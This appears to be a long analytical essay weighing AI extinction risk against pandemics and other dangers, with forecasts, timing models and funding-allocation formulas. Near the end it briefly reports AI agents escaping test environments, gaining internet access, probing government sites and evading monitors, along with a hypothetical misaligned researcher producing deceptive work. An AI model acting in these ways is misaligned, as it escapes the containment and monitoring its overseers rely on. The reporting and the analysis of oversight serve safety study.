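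The commissioners gave two estimates of the probability of extinction through AI: 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces both numbers to the 2022 tournament, so the commission's report is not independent support for the tournament's forecasts. Those forecasts were also four years old, and the participants made them shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

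### Counting near misses

For some dangers, researchers have a record to start from. NASA puts the chance of a species-threatening asteroid impact this century at essentially zero, according to Broad and Metz. For nuclear war, the Lancet commissioners counted 22 weapons accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The close calls happened about once every three years, and none led to nuclear war.

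Even with this record, estimating the risk takes a great deal of judgement. If each of the 21 close calls had a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war over the period was 19%, but at 10% each it was 89%, and humanity was very lucky. The record is consistent with both assumptions, and neither gives the chance that a war would kill everyone.

AI has even fewer past events to count. The unauthorised break-ins of 2026 might be the first entries in a similar record, but forecasters can learn very little from them about how often a far more capable system would cause a catastrophe. The Lancet commissioners acknowledged that no malicious AI event of global size had happened, and that their forecasters showed "wide divergence" about the risk.

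James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. For example, people worry more about flying than driving, though driving is more dangerous. This tendency may explain some of the fear of AI, but it can't show that the fear is excessive. Researchers can count crashes and passengers to show that people misjudge the risk of flying, but they have no such data for superintelligence.

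Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a more direct comparison. Asked whether he worried more about an AI or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, he said, "The worry is the virus." He thought AI was still very far from being able to kill on that scale. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI to be a more likely cause of extinction than a virus later in the century. The Oxford conference participants gave much the same pair of answers in 2008.

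### Who answers, and what they have in common

People who believe that AI might destroy humanity are more likely to study the question and to answer surveys about it. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew Oxford's effective altruists in their early years, told Broad and Metz that many thinkers fit every new event into a story they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that the discussion was still framed as it had been before modern neural networks took off.

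The tournament offers some support for this complaint. In a questionnaire afterwards, about 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so shared assumptions could explain part of the gap between the two panels. Korman and DeMoss explain where the worry came from, but an old belief can still be correct, and anyone who wants to dismiss this one still has to answer the argument about training and power.

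Selection can also bias survey results in the other direction. People who think advanced AI is harmless or impossible may ignore a survey about extinction, but so may busy engineers with private doubts about their product. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied.

People who build AI often give much higher estimates than the tournament's panels. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was greater than 10%. Anderson points out that this is over three times what the AI specialists gave for the whole century. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has given a 20% chance of "annihilation". The three numbers aren't directly comparable, because Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction.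 They also aren't a representative sample of the industry, because reporters quote people partly for their startling numbers.

### How stable the answers are

Grace and colleagues worded their question about AI in several ways and put each version to different researchers. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction or severe loss of power caused by future advances in AI, but 10% when the question covered only cases caused by people failing to control the AI. Those cases are a subset of the first group, so they can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in two separate surveys therefore means little, because a small change in wording can double the answer.

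The tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading others, but most of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates remained.

The institute then tried again with a smaller group. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's reasons for about eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so an average of the two would represent almost nobody's opinion.

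The two sides' failure to converge suggests that neither had evidence strong enough to persuade an informed opponent, though it does not mean that both are equally likely to be right. In such cases, a funder learns more from the reasons behind the estimates than from combining them.

One way to check the participants' judgement is to look at their short-term predictions, which were poor on AI. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both panels also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

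Anyone whose low estimate of the danger rested on slow progress should now raise it. But some sceptics expected people to keep control of capable systems, and faster progress does not refute that. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

In a recent post that Broad and Metz describe, Ord judged that the risk of a climate catastrophe had fallen and the risk of a nuclear disaster had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. His estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics therefore remains serious, since it is more than 300 times his estimate for all natural hazards combined. Broad and Metz, however, present it as a sign that scientists consider the threat low.

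McAleese argues that rough estimates are good enough for comparing existential risks, because the risks differ by several orders of magnitude. This is true of AI and asteroids. Ord's figure for AI is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids, so he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing their order. But Ord and the tournament's specialists both put the risk from AI at only three times the risk from engineered pandemics, so a fourfold error in either number could reverse the order.

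## How time horizons and the order of arrival change the ranking

Nuclear war could break out in any year, but a superintelligence can endanger people only once somebody has built it. If it turned out well, it might protect them from every other danger. Estimates for a whole century, such as Toby Ord's, don't show these effects of timing. Two people who accept all his figures can still rank the risks differently, because they expect AGI in different decades or want technologies to arrive in a different order.

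If a state risk such as nuclear war has a probability of *p* a year, its cumulative probability over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. The step risk of creating superintelligence doesn't grow just because people wait, and it may shrink if they use the time to prepare.

### Superintelligence first

Five years before Yudkowsky's chapter, Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), for much the same reasons, that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He thought somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually if it was possible, so humanity could not avoid that gamble by waiting. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

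Suppose engineered pathogens and other new technologies carry a step risk of 8%, and superintelligence carries a step risk of 10%. The chance of surviving both is about 83% (0.92 × 0.90). If superintelligence comes first and removes the other dangers, the chance of survival is 90%.

Hurrying AI leaves less time to work on alignment, which McAleese considers the main problem with this strategy. He guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. If so, bringing superintelligence forward by seven years would cancel the whole gain in the example.

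Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, can change the order of arrival without hurrying AI. For example, the proposed moratorium on mirror bacteria would postpone one danger without leaving alignment researchers less time. McAleese recommends this approach but accepts that it may need more international cooperation than governments can manage.

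### Too late to help, or a source of new dangers

The LessWrong critic objected in 2010 that AGI might come too late to help with the other risks. This is less of a worry if AGI is a few years away, but some forecasters still expect it to take decades.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an unusual argument from Kenzi Amodei that the dangers before AGI may be larger than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them. At least one step between the formation of a star and the rise of such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard, and this step is often called the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of humanity, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage. A runaway superintelligence is unlikely to be the cause, because it would probably spread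 through space and be as visible as its makers would have been. In that case, the filter is more likely to be a danger that comes before AI.

Commenters gave two good replies. The first is that a superintelligence might destroy its makers and never leave their planet. The second is that the known dangers look much too small to stop nearly every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step is in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin, so the argument is a weak basis for setting a budget.

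A more practical objection is that AI may speed up the dangers it is supposed to remove. Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. He relied on its good intentions to make this safe, but less capable systems can also speed up research, and they do so for whoever uses them. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, points out that automated research could change the world that still more powerful AI arrives in, and suggests advancing beneficial uses first.

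Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, applies this to pandemics. Early AI might raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic before a superintelligence exists to prevent one. Conflict between great powers might also be especially likely in those years. It may therefore not be possible for superintelligence to arrive before the biological danger, because the AI systems that lead to it could bring that danger forward. This is a reason to strengthen biosecurity now, but also, as Forethought acknowledges, a reason to hurry through the dangerous period.

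### What a year's delay is worth

McAleese's 2022 report compares the risk that delay adds with the risk it removes. He guesses that each year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, and he uses Ord's estimates for the other risks. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters together come to only about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove over 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thinks humanity could then wait a thousand years without much state risk building up.

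New technologies change the result. Adding Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, brings the total for human-made risks apart from AI to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year if the risk is spread evenly.

Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if somebody builds it today, *d* the amount by which a year's delay would reduce that chance, and *h* the chance that something else causes a catastrophe during the year. Assume that an aligned superintelligence would end all the other risks. The chance of coming through safely is 1 − *a* without the delay and (1 − *h*)(1 − *a* + *d*) with it. Waiting is better if

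*d* > *h*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *h*)

which is roughly *h*(1 − *a*) when *h* is small. The factor 1 − *a* appears because a superintelligence that goes wrong rescues nobody. The table shows how large the benefit of a year's delay has to be under different assumptions.

| Assumption | AI risk if built now | Other risk per year that AGI would end | Cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
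| Ord's figures, spread evenly | 10% | 0.09% | 0.08 points |
| The same, with McAleese's higher AI risk | 50% | 0.09% | 0.045 points |
| AGI would end only half of the other risk | 10% | 0.045% | 0.04 points |
| The century's other risk all falls in one decade | 10% | 0.9% | 0.8 points |
| Only state risks matter | 50% | 0.003% | 0.0015 points |

McAleese's guess of one point is enough in every row, but only barely if the other dangers are concentrated in a single decade, which could happen if AI suddenly made pathogens much easier to design. Ord's figures may also understate the danger in a world without AGI if they already allow for the chance that AGI arrives partway through the century and ends the other risks.

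McAleese says his estimate needs to be right only to within a factor of ten, which is true when he compares AI with state risks. But one percentage point is only about eleven times the 0.09% from human-made dangers, so a tenfold error would leave the two almost equal.

The guess also assumes steady progress that would solve alignment in about 50 years, starting from a risk of 50%. If each year's work instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year would still lower the risk by one percentage point, but each later year would lower it by less. Waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 120 years, when the risk from AI had fallen to about 4%.

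A badly arranged delay might even increase the risk. If only the careful developers stopped, the others would catch up. If chips kept improving during the pause, many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. McAleese thinks slowing the hardware too might be better, and according to the summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks faster hardware is probably bad on balance. A war during the delay could also make cooperation on AI harder.

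### Whose lives the delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to develop superintelligence from the viewpoint of people already alive. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so people could rationally accept a high chance of catastrophe. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best strategy was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully.

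The formula above shows roughly why the answer changes. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of humanity, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them, then for existing people *h* is about 0.75% instead of 0.09%. With a 10% risk from AI, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Waiting would still be worthwhile if McAleese's guess is right, but not if the reduction in risk is half as large.

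Bostrom does not claim to have settled when superintelligence should arrive. In his online introduction to the paper, titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later and might never do it. Someone who values future generations as he did in 2013 can accept the surgery comparison and still want a longer delay.

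### When forecasters expect AGI

Ord collected several forecasts in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. The people in the table are Anthropic's Dario Amodei; Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; Ord himself; and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI. Ord points out that they are not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
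|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
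| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Amodei's forecast has about a year left, and Mollick's verdict of "almost" on Fable 5.2 is a reason not to dismiss it. But even a system that met Amodei's definition might not have the effects Ord describes for some time, because companies and laboratories would first have to start using it.

The ranges of these forecasts matter more than their medians. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI very soon, and he considers 2028 the most likely year, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. Ord calculates that this forecast implies a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. On this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

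Forecasts have also changed a lot. Within five years, the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, fell from about 50 years to about five. Ord concludes that people should consider a wide range of dates instead of settling on an early or late one, because well-informed experts disagree and most of them are very unsure themselves.

### How the date changes what to fund

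If an aligned AGI would end the other risks, work on those risks matters mainly for the years before it arrives. At 0.09% a year, the other risks add up to about 0.45% over five years and 4.4% over fifty. A programme that cut them by a tenth would prevent about 0.04 percentage points of risk if AGI came in five years, and ten times as much if it came in fifty. Short timelines therefore move AI up the ranking, unless AI makes the intervening years much more dangerous. If AGI would not end the other risks, its early arrival is a much weaker reason to neglect them.

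Short timelines also favour projects that work quickly. DNA screening that companies can adopt this year might help whether timelines are short or long, but a laboratory that takes eight years to build might open too late.

Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happened in 2027, one of today's leading American companies would probably lead, and governments would have little time to respond. The most useful work would include detailed plans based on safety techniques that already exist. By 2035 today's students could be experienced researchers, and politicians now running for junior offices might hold important ones. By 2045 China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, so building up AI safety research in China would matter much more.

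People often argue that anyone worried about AI should focus on the earliest dates at which it might arrive, because the risk of AI takeover is highest then and the fewest people are prepared. Forethought replies that a later arrival leaves more time to build up money and knowledge. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six.

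Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this. Donors may do more good by planning for somewhat later dates, because it is hard to spend billions of pounds well in a year or two.

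The estimate for 2045 is lower still, largely because Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. This is a political forecast, and someone who thinks American companies or officials would also misuse such power could rank the dates differently.

### When work does the most good

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers and advised them to leave most research on specific risks until later. Somebody who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that engineers have built another kind, or that a different risk mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

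Some other work is more valuable early. Finding out that a movement is going in the wrong direction helps most before it has gone far. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in stages, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of planning, training and recruitment, followed by more direct research.

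He relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Much of that time has passed, and many forecasts now predict an earlier arrival, so his reasoning supports more direct research on AI today than it did then. His original advice may still be right for a danger that is decades away.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to prepare for AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely. If AI comes late, many people will have worked on its safety by then. If it comes early, only those already working on its safety can help, so each of them makes a larger difference.

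He puts this into a formula. S stands for AI arriving within 20 years of 2015, and L for its arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work aimed at S, compared with the same amount aimed at L, is

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

*p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The last fraction comes from assuming that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra researcher then makes ten times as much difference in a field of ten as in a field of a hundred.

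Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work for the early case was about three times as valuable, even though they thought that case was less than a quarter as likely.

This calculation assumes that work done today does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each contribution keeps the whole field larger from then on. Under this assumption, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The median estimate was three times as much for the later case, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between. There were only five to eight estimates of each quantity,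 and they varied enough to reverse the answer.

His early period ends in 2035, and several of the forecasters above would now consider the early case more likely. If the two cases were equally probable and nothing else had changed, his calculations would favour early preparation by factors of 15 and 3. But many more people now work on AI safety, so the early case is less neglected than it was. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a separate model and also concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

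Ord thinks that specialists may have taken this too far. He regrets assuming there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. If it would do twice as much good as his best quick project without that risk, it is still the better choice. He wants governments and the wider world to prepare more for early AI, and specialists to start more projects that need five years or longer.

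### The time of perils

All these calculations assume that preventing an existential catastrophe is enormously valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this assumption is harder to defend if the risk is high in every century. He develops the argument in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model based on Ord's work.

Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is

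*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

That is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% a century, but almost a thousand times if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything expected after it, so the benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether that risk is 20% or 0.1%. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also shortens the expected future they are saving.

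This result changes if later centuries are more valuable, for example because more people are alive and their lives are better. But under a 20% risk the effect is modest. Even if value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

The future becomes much more valuable if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. Thorstad models this as *N* centuries at 20% risk, followed by a much lower risk forever. The table gives his results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of *v*.

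| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares the short and long versions to two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying. One has to get through a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. The other has to get through a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so might do better to enjoy the time left.

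Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall soon enough or far enough. People may become wiser, but he sees no reason to expect the enormous gain in wisdom this would take. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI and economic growth, argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

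AGI might bring the fall in risk that Thorstad is looking for. He mentions this in a footnote but doesn't pursue it, because it raises too many questions for one paper. McAleese treats it as almost true by definition, since an aligned superintelligence would be able to eliminate all further risks. If AGI brought the risk down to 0.1% in every century after this one, Thorstad's formula would value cutting this century's risk by a tenth at about 20 centuries of human life.

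But an aligned superintelligence would not necessarily make the world safe. If many governments and companies had one, they might use it to invent new weapons. A single group with one might be able to keep the peace, but it could also hold power permanently. Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might serve only its creators. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might be an existential catastrophe under his definition, even if the chance of extinction were close to zero.

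People who do expect AGI to end the time of perils have a strong reason to care about AI, but also about surviving until it arrives. If the risk from AI is 10%, preventing one percentage point of extinction risk from an earlier pandemic is worth 90% as much as preventing one point from AI, because humanity would still have to survive the arrival of AGI. If the risk from AI is 50%, the same reduction in pandemic risk is worth half as much. Expecting a safer world after AGI therefore does not, by itself, move biological risks far down the ranking.

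## Whether more effort would reduce each risk

Funders need to know how likely each catastrophe is, when it might come, and what another million dollars would change. Nobody can directly measure the effect of extra money on an existential risk, so people use a simple formula and whatever evidence they can find that past effort has worked.

### Three ratios

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the tests that 80,000 Hours uses into ratios:

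- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three together cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Solving 1% of the problem removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. If a 1% increase in spending, or $1 million, solves 0.2% of the problem, it removes 0.02 percentage points.

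*Against neglectedness* objects that the middle terms are pointless because they cancel, leaving only the good done per dollar. The formula also breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because any spending is then an infinite percentage increase. Both points are correct, but the split is still useful in practice because people can estimate the size of a risk and look up what the world spends on it, which leaves tractability as the hard part.

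### AI and engineered pathogens compared

Assume that each doubling of resources removes the same share *k* of a risk *p*, which now receives resources *R*. Adding an amount *x* then reduces the risk by

*pk* × log₂(1 + *x*/*R*)

and when *x* is small, the reduction per extra dollar is

*pk*/(*R* ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If *k* is the same for two risks, the better target is the one with more risk per dollar already spent. A risk three times as large as another loses its lead once it gets three times the money.

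The best like-for-like spending figures come from a single donor. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its grants for AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in 2026 by September.

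Other donors matter too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals include some double counting. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that private foundations spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity and that the US government spent $24.3 billion on it in 2023.

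The table applies the formula to these figures, using Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and assuming that *k* is 10% for both. The last two columns show how much an extra $1 million a year would reduce the risk, in chances per million.

| Spending counted | On AI | On pathogens | Benefit of $1m more on AI | Benefit of $1m more on pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
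| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351m | $65m | 41 | 74 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 so far or expected | $1bn | $150m | 14 | 32 |
| AI safety funders in 2025, all biosecurity foundations | $570m | $1bn | 25 | 4.8 |
| AI safety funders in 2025, US government biosecurity | $570m | $24.3bn | 25 | 0.2 |

The value of 10% for *k* is only an illustration. A different value would change the last two columns but not the ratio between them.

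In the first row, the AI risk is three times as large but gets more than five times the money, so the next million dollars does nearly twice as much good in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants would have to reach about $333 million in 2026 for the next million to do as much good in AI. If the superforecasters are right that AI is 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, the next million would do about seven times as much good in AI as in biosecurity, on the 2025 figures.

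The lower rows reverse the ranking because they count far more spending on biology. How much of that spending to count is a matter of judgement. Most of the foundations' money goes to vaccine research and disease surveillance, and only about 4% to work aimed at global catastrophes. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, likewise finds that most government spending on health security does not target the most extreme pandemics. Yet ordinary vaccine research might still help in an extreme pandemic. If 1% of the American budget were as useful as targeted grants, it would add $243 million to the pathogen total and put AI back ahead.

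The biosecurity estimates are also rough. They took less than 40 hours to compile, and a reader found that an early version had mistaken a five-year budget request for a yearly one. The AI totals leave out what companies spend on making their own models safe. Some money belongs in both totals, since *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* names AI as one reason to expect greater biological risk.

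Like funding, the number of people working on AI safety appears to have grown rapidly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on matters such as policy, compared with 400 in total in 2022. A commenter thought it had missed dozens of organisations, which may partly explain why 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure of a few thousand people.

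### Why equal tractability is doubtful

Cotton-Barratt assumed that every doubling of effort helps equally on problems whose difficulty nobody knows. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses this assumption to argue that tractability varies less than people think. Take a problem on which one doubling of effort has a 10% chance of success. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. With that much more effort, humanity could probably make progress even on very hard problems. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

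Even if this is right, a hundredfold range is far too wide to determine whether AI or pathogens should rank higher. Pathogens lead by a factor of 1.8 in the first row of the table, so AI would regain the lead if alignment were just twice as tractable as biosecurity.

The model also fails when people know something about the structure of a problem. One commenter gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could supply billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. Other problems have steady returns. Clearing a heap of rubbish costs about the same per tonne until the heap is gone, and the returns from buying protective masks for hospital staff are similarly steady, at least until all the staff have one.

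Alignment might be a problem that no one knows how to approach. Another commenter reported that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said the institute saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. If so, *k* for alignment research is close to zero, and money would be better spent on persuading governments to stop AI development. But a policy campaign could make things worse. Luke Muehlhauser, who now recommends AI grants at Coefficient Giving, reportedly said that almost all the AI governance proposals he had looked into were as likely to do harm as good.

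Recent growth in funding can be used to check the 10% figure crudely. Coefficient Giving's AI budget is on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, or roughly two and a half doublings. If the whole field had grown at that rate and each doubling removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk from AI should fall by nearly a quarter. Nobody has shown such a fall, but much of the money, including $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026, is too recent to have produced results.

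### Neglect as a bad sign

A neglected problem should offer easy gains, unless people neglect it because they have found nothing useful to do. *Other Existential Risks* raised this possibility about AI in 2010. It also applies to more ordinary causes. A commenter on the tractability essay had studied how to help people adapt to extreme heat, but had to rule it out as a target for donations because no organisation could take the money.

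AI safety seems to have been in a similar position until recently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped recommend grants for a fund backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, as he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. The early neglect therefore partly reflected a lack of people and organisations, which money and time could supply. Having more good applicants doesn't necessarily mean the risk is lower, since grant-makers judge proposals before anyone knows whether they will work.

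The field may soon find out how quickly returns diminish. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. A tenth of the lower figure would be twice the amount expected in 2026 from the funders on Manifund's list. On the logarithmic model, doubling the total halves the value of the next dollar. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own growth and that organisations need time to hire and expand. Money that arrives all at once may therefore do less good than the model implies.

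### What effort on AI has achieved

Inspections provide the best evidence that AI safety work can reduce danger. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the inspectors had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Donors fund some of this inspection capacity, and Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

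Finding and closing a specific hole is a real but modest improvement. It makes today's agents easier to contain but does not show how to give a much more capable system the right goals. The same funder is putting more money into trying to solve that problem, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Money might buy more alignment research if AI systems can do part of it. METR's finding about Anthropic is encouraging, but METR's measure favours work with easily checked results, and alignment has few of those. A researcher can run a program to see if it works, but it is much harder to tell whether a model would still behave well once it was strong enough to resist correction. A misaligned automated researcher could also produce work that only looked sound.

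OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its leading models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Another model gained limited internet access in September, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company had paused training for the second time in three months. The second pause lasted 11 days.

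The delay itself did little to reduce risk. Stephen McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk. At that rate, 11 days would remove 0.03 points, assuming the whole industry stopped, which OpenAI's rivals did not have to do.

How OpenAI used the time matters more. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI patched the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. These changes probably made another escape of the same kind less likely, but the evidence comes from OpenAI itself,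 and the September incident happened after an earlier round of improvements.

Employees at AI companies also signed an open letter in the summer, calling for the industry to pace its development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman called the letter "very important" and said OpenAI had helped word it, but he would not use the word "deceleration" when a reporter asked about slowing down. The letter may have made it easier for companies to pause, but it did not bind any of them, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop in August without it.

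Legislation could apply to every company at once, unlike a voluntary pause. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. This helps outsiders notice danger but does not forbid much. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. It is still only a bill, but if it passed and other countries followed, it could reduce the risk far more than any inspection. Altman says he is open to compulsory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot".

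### When safety work speeds up AI

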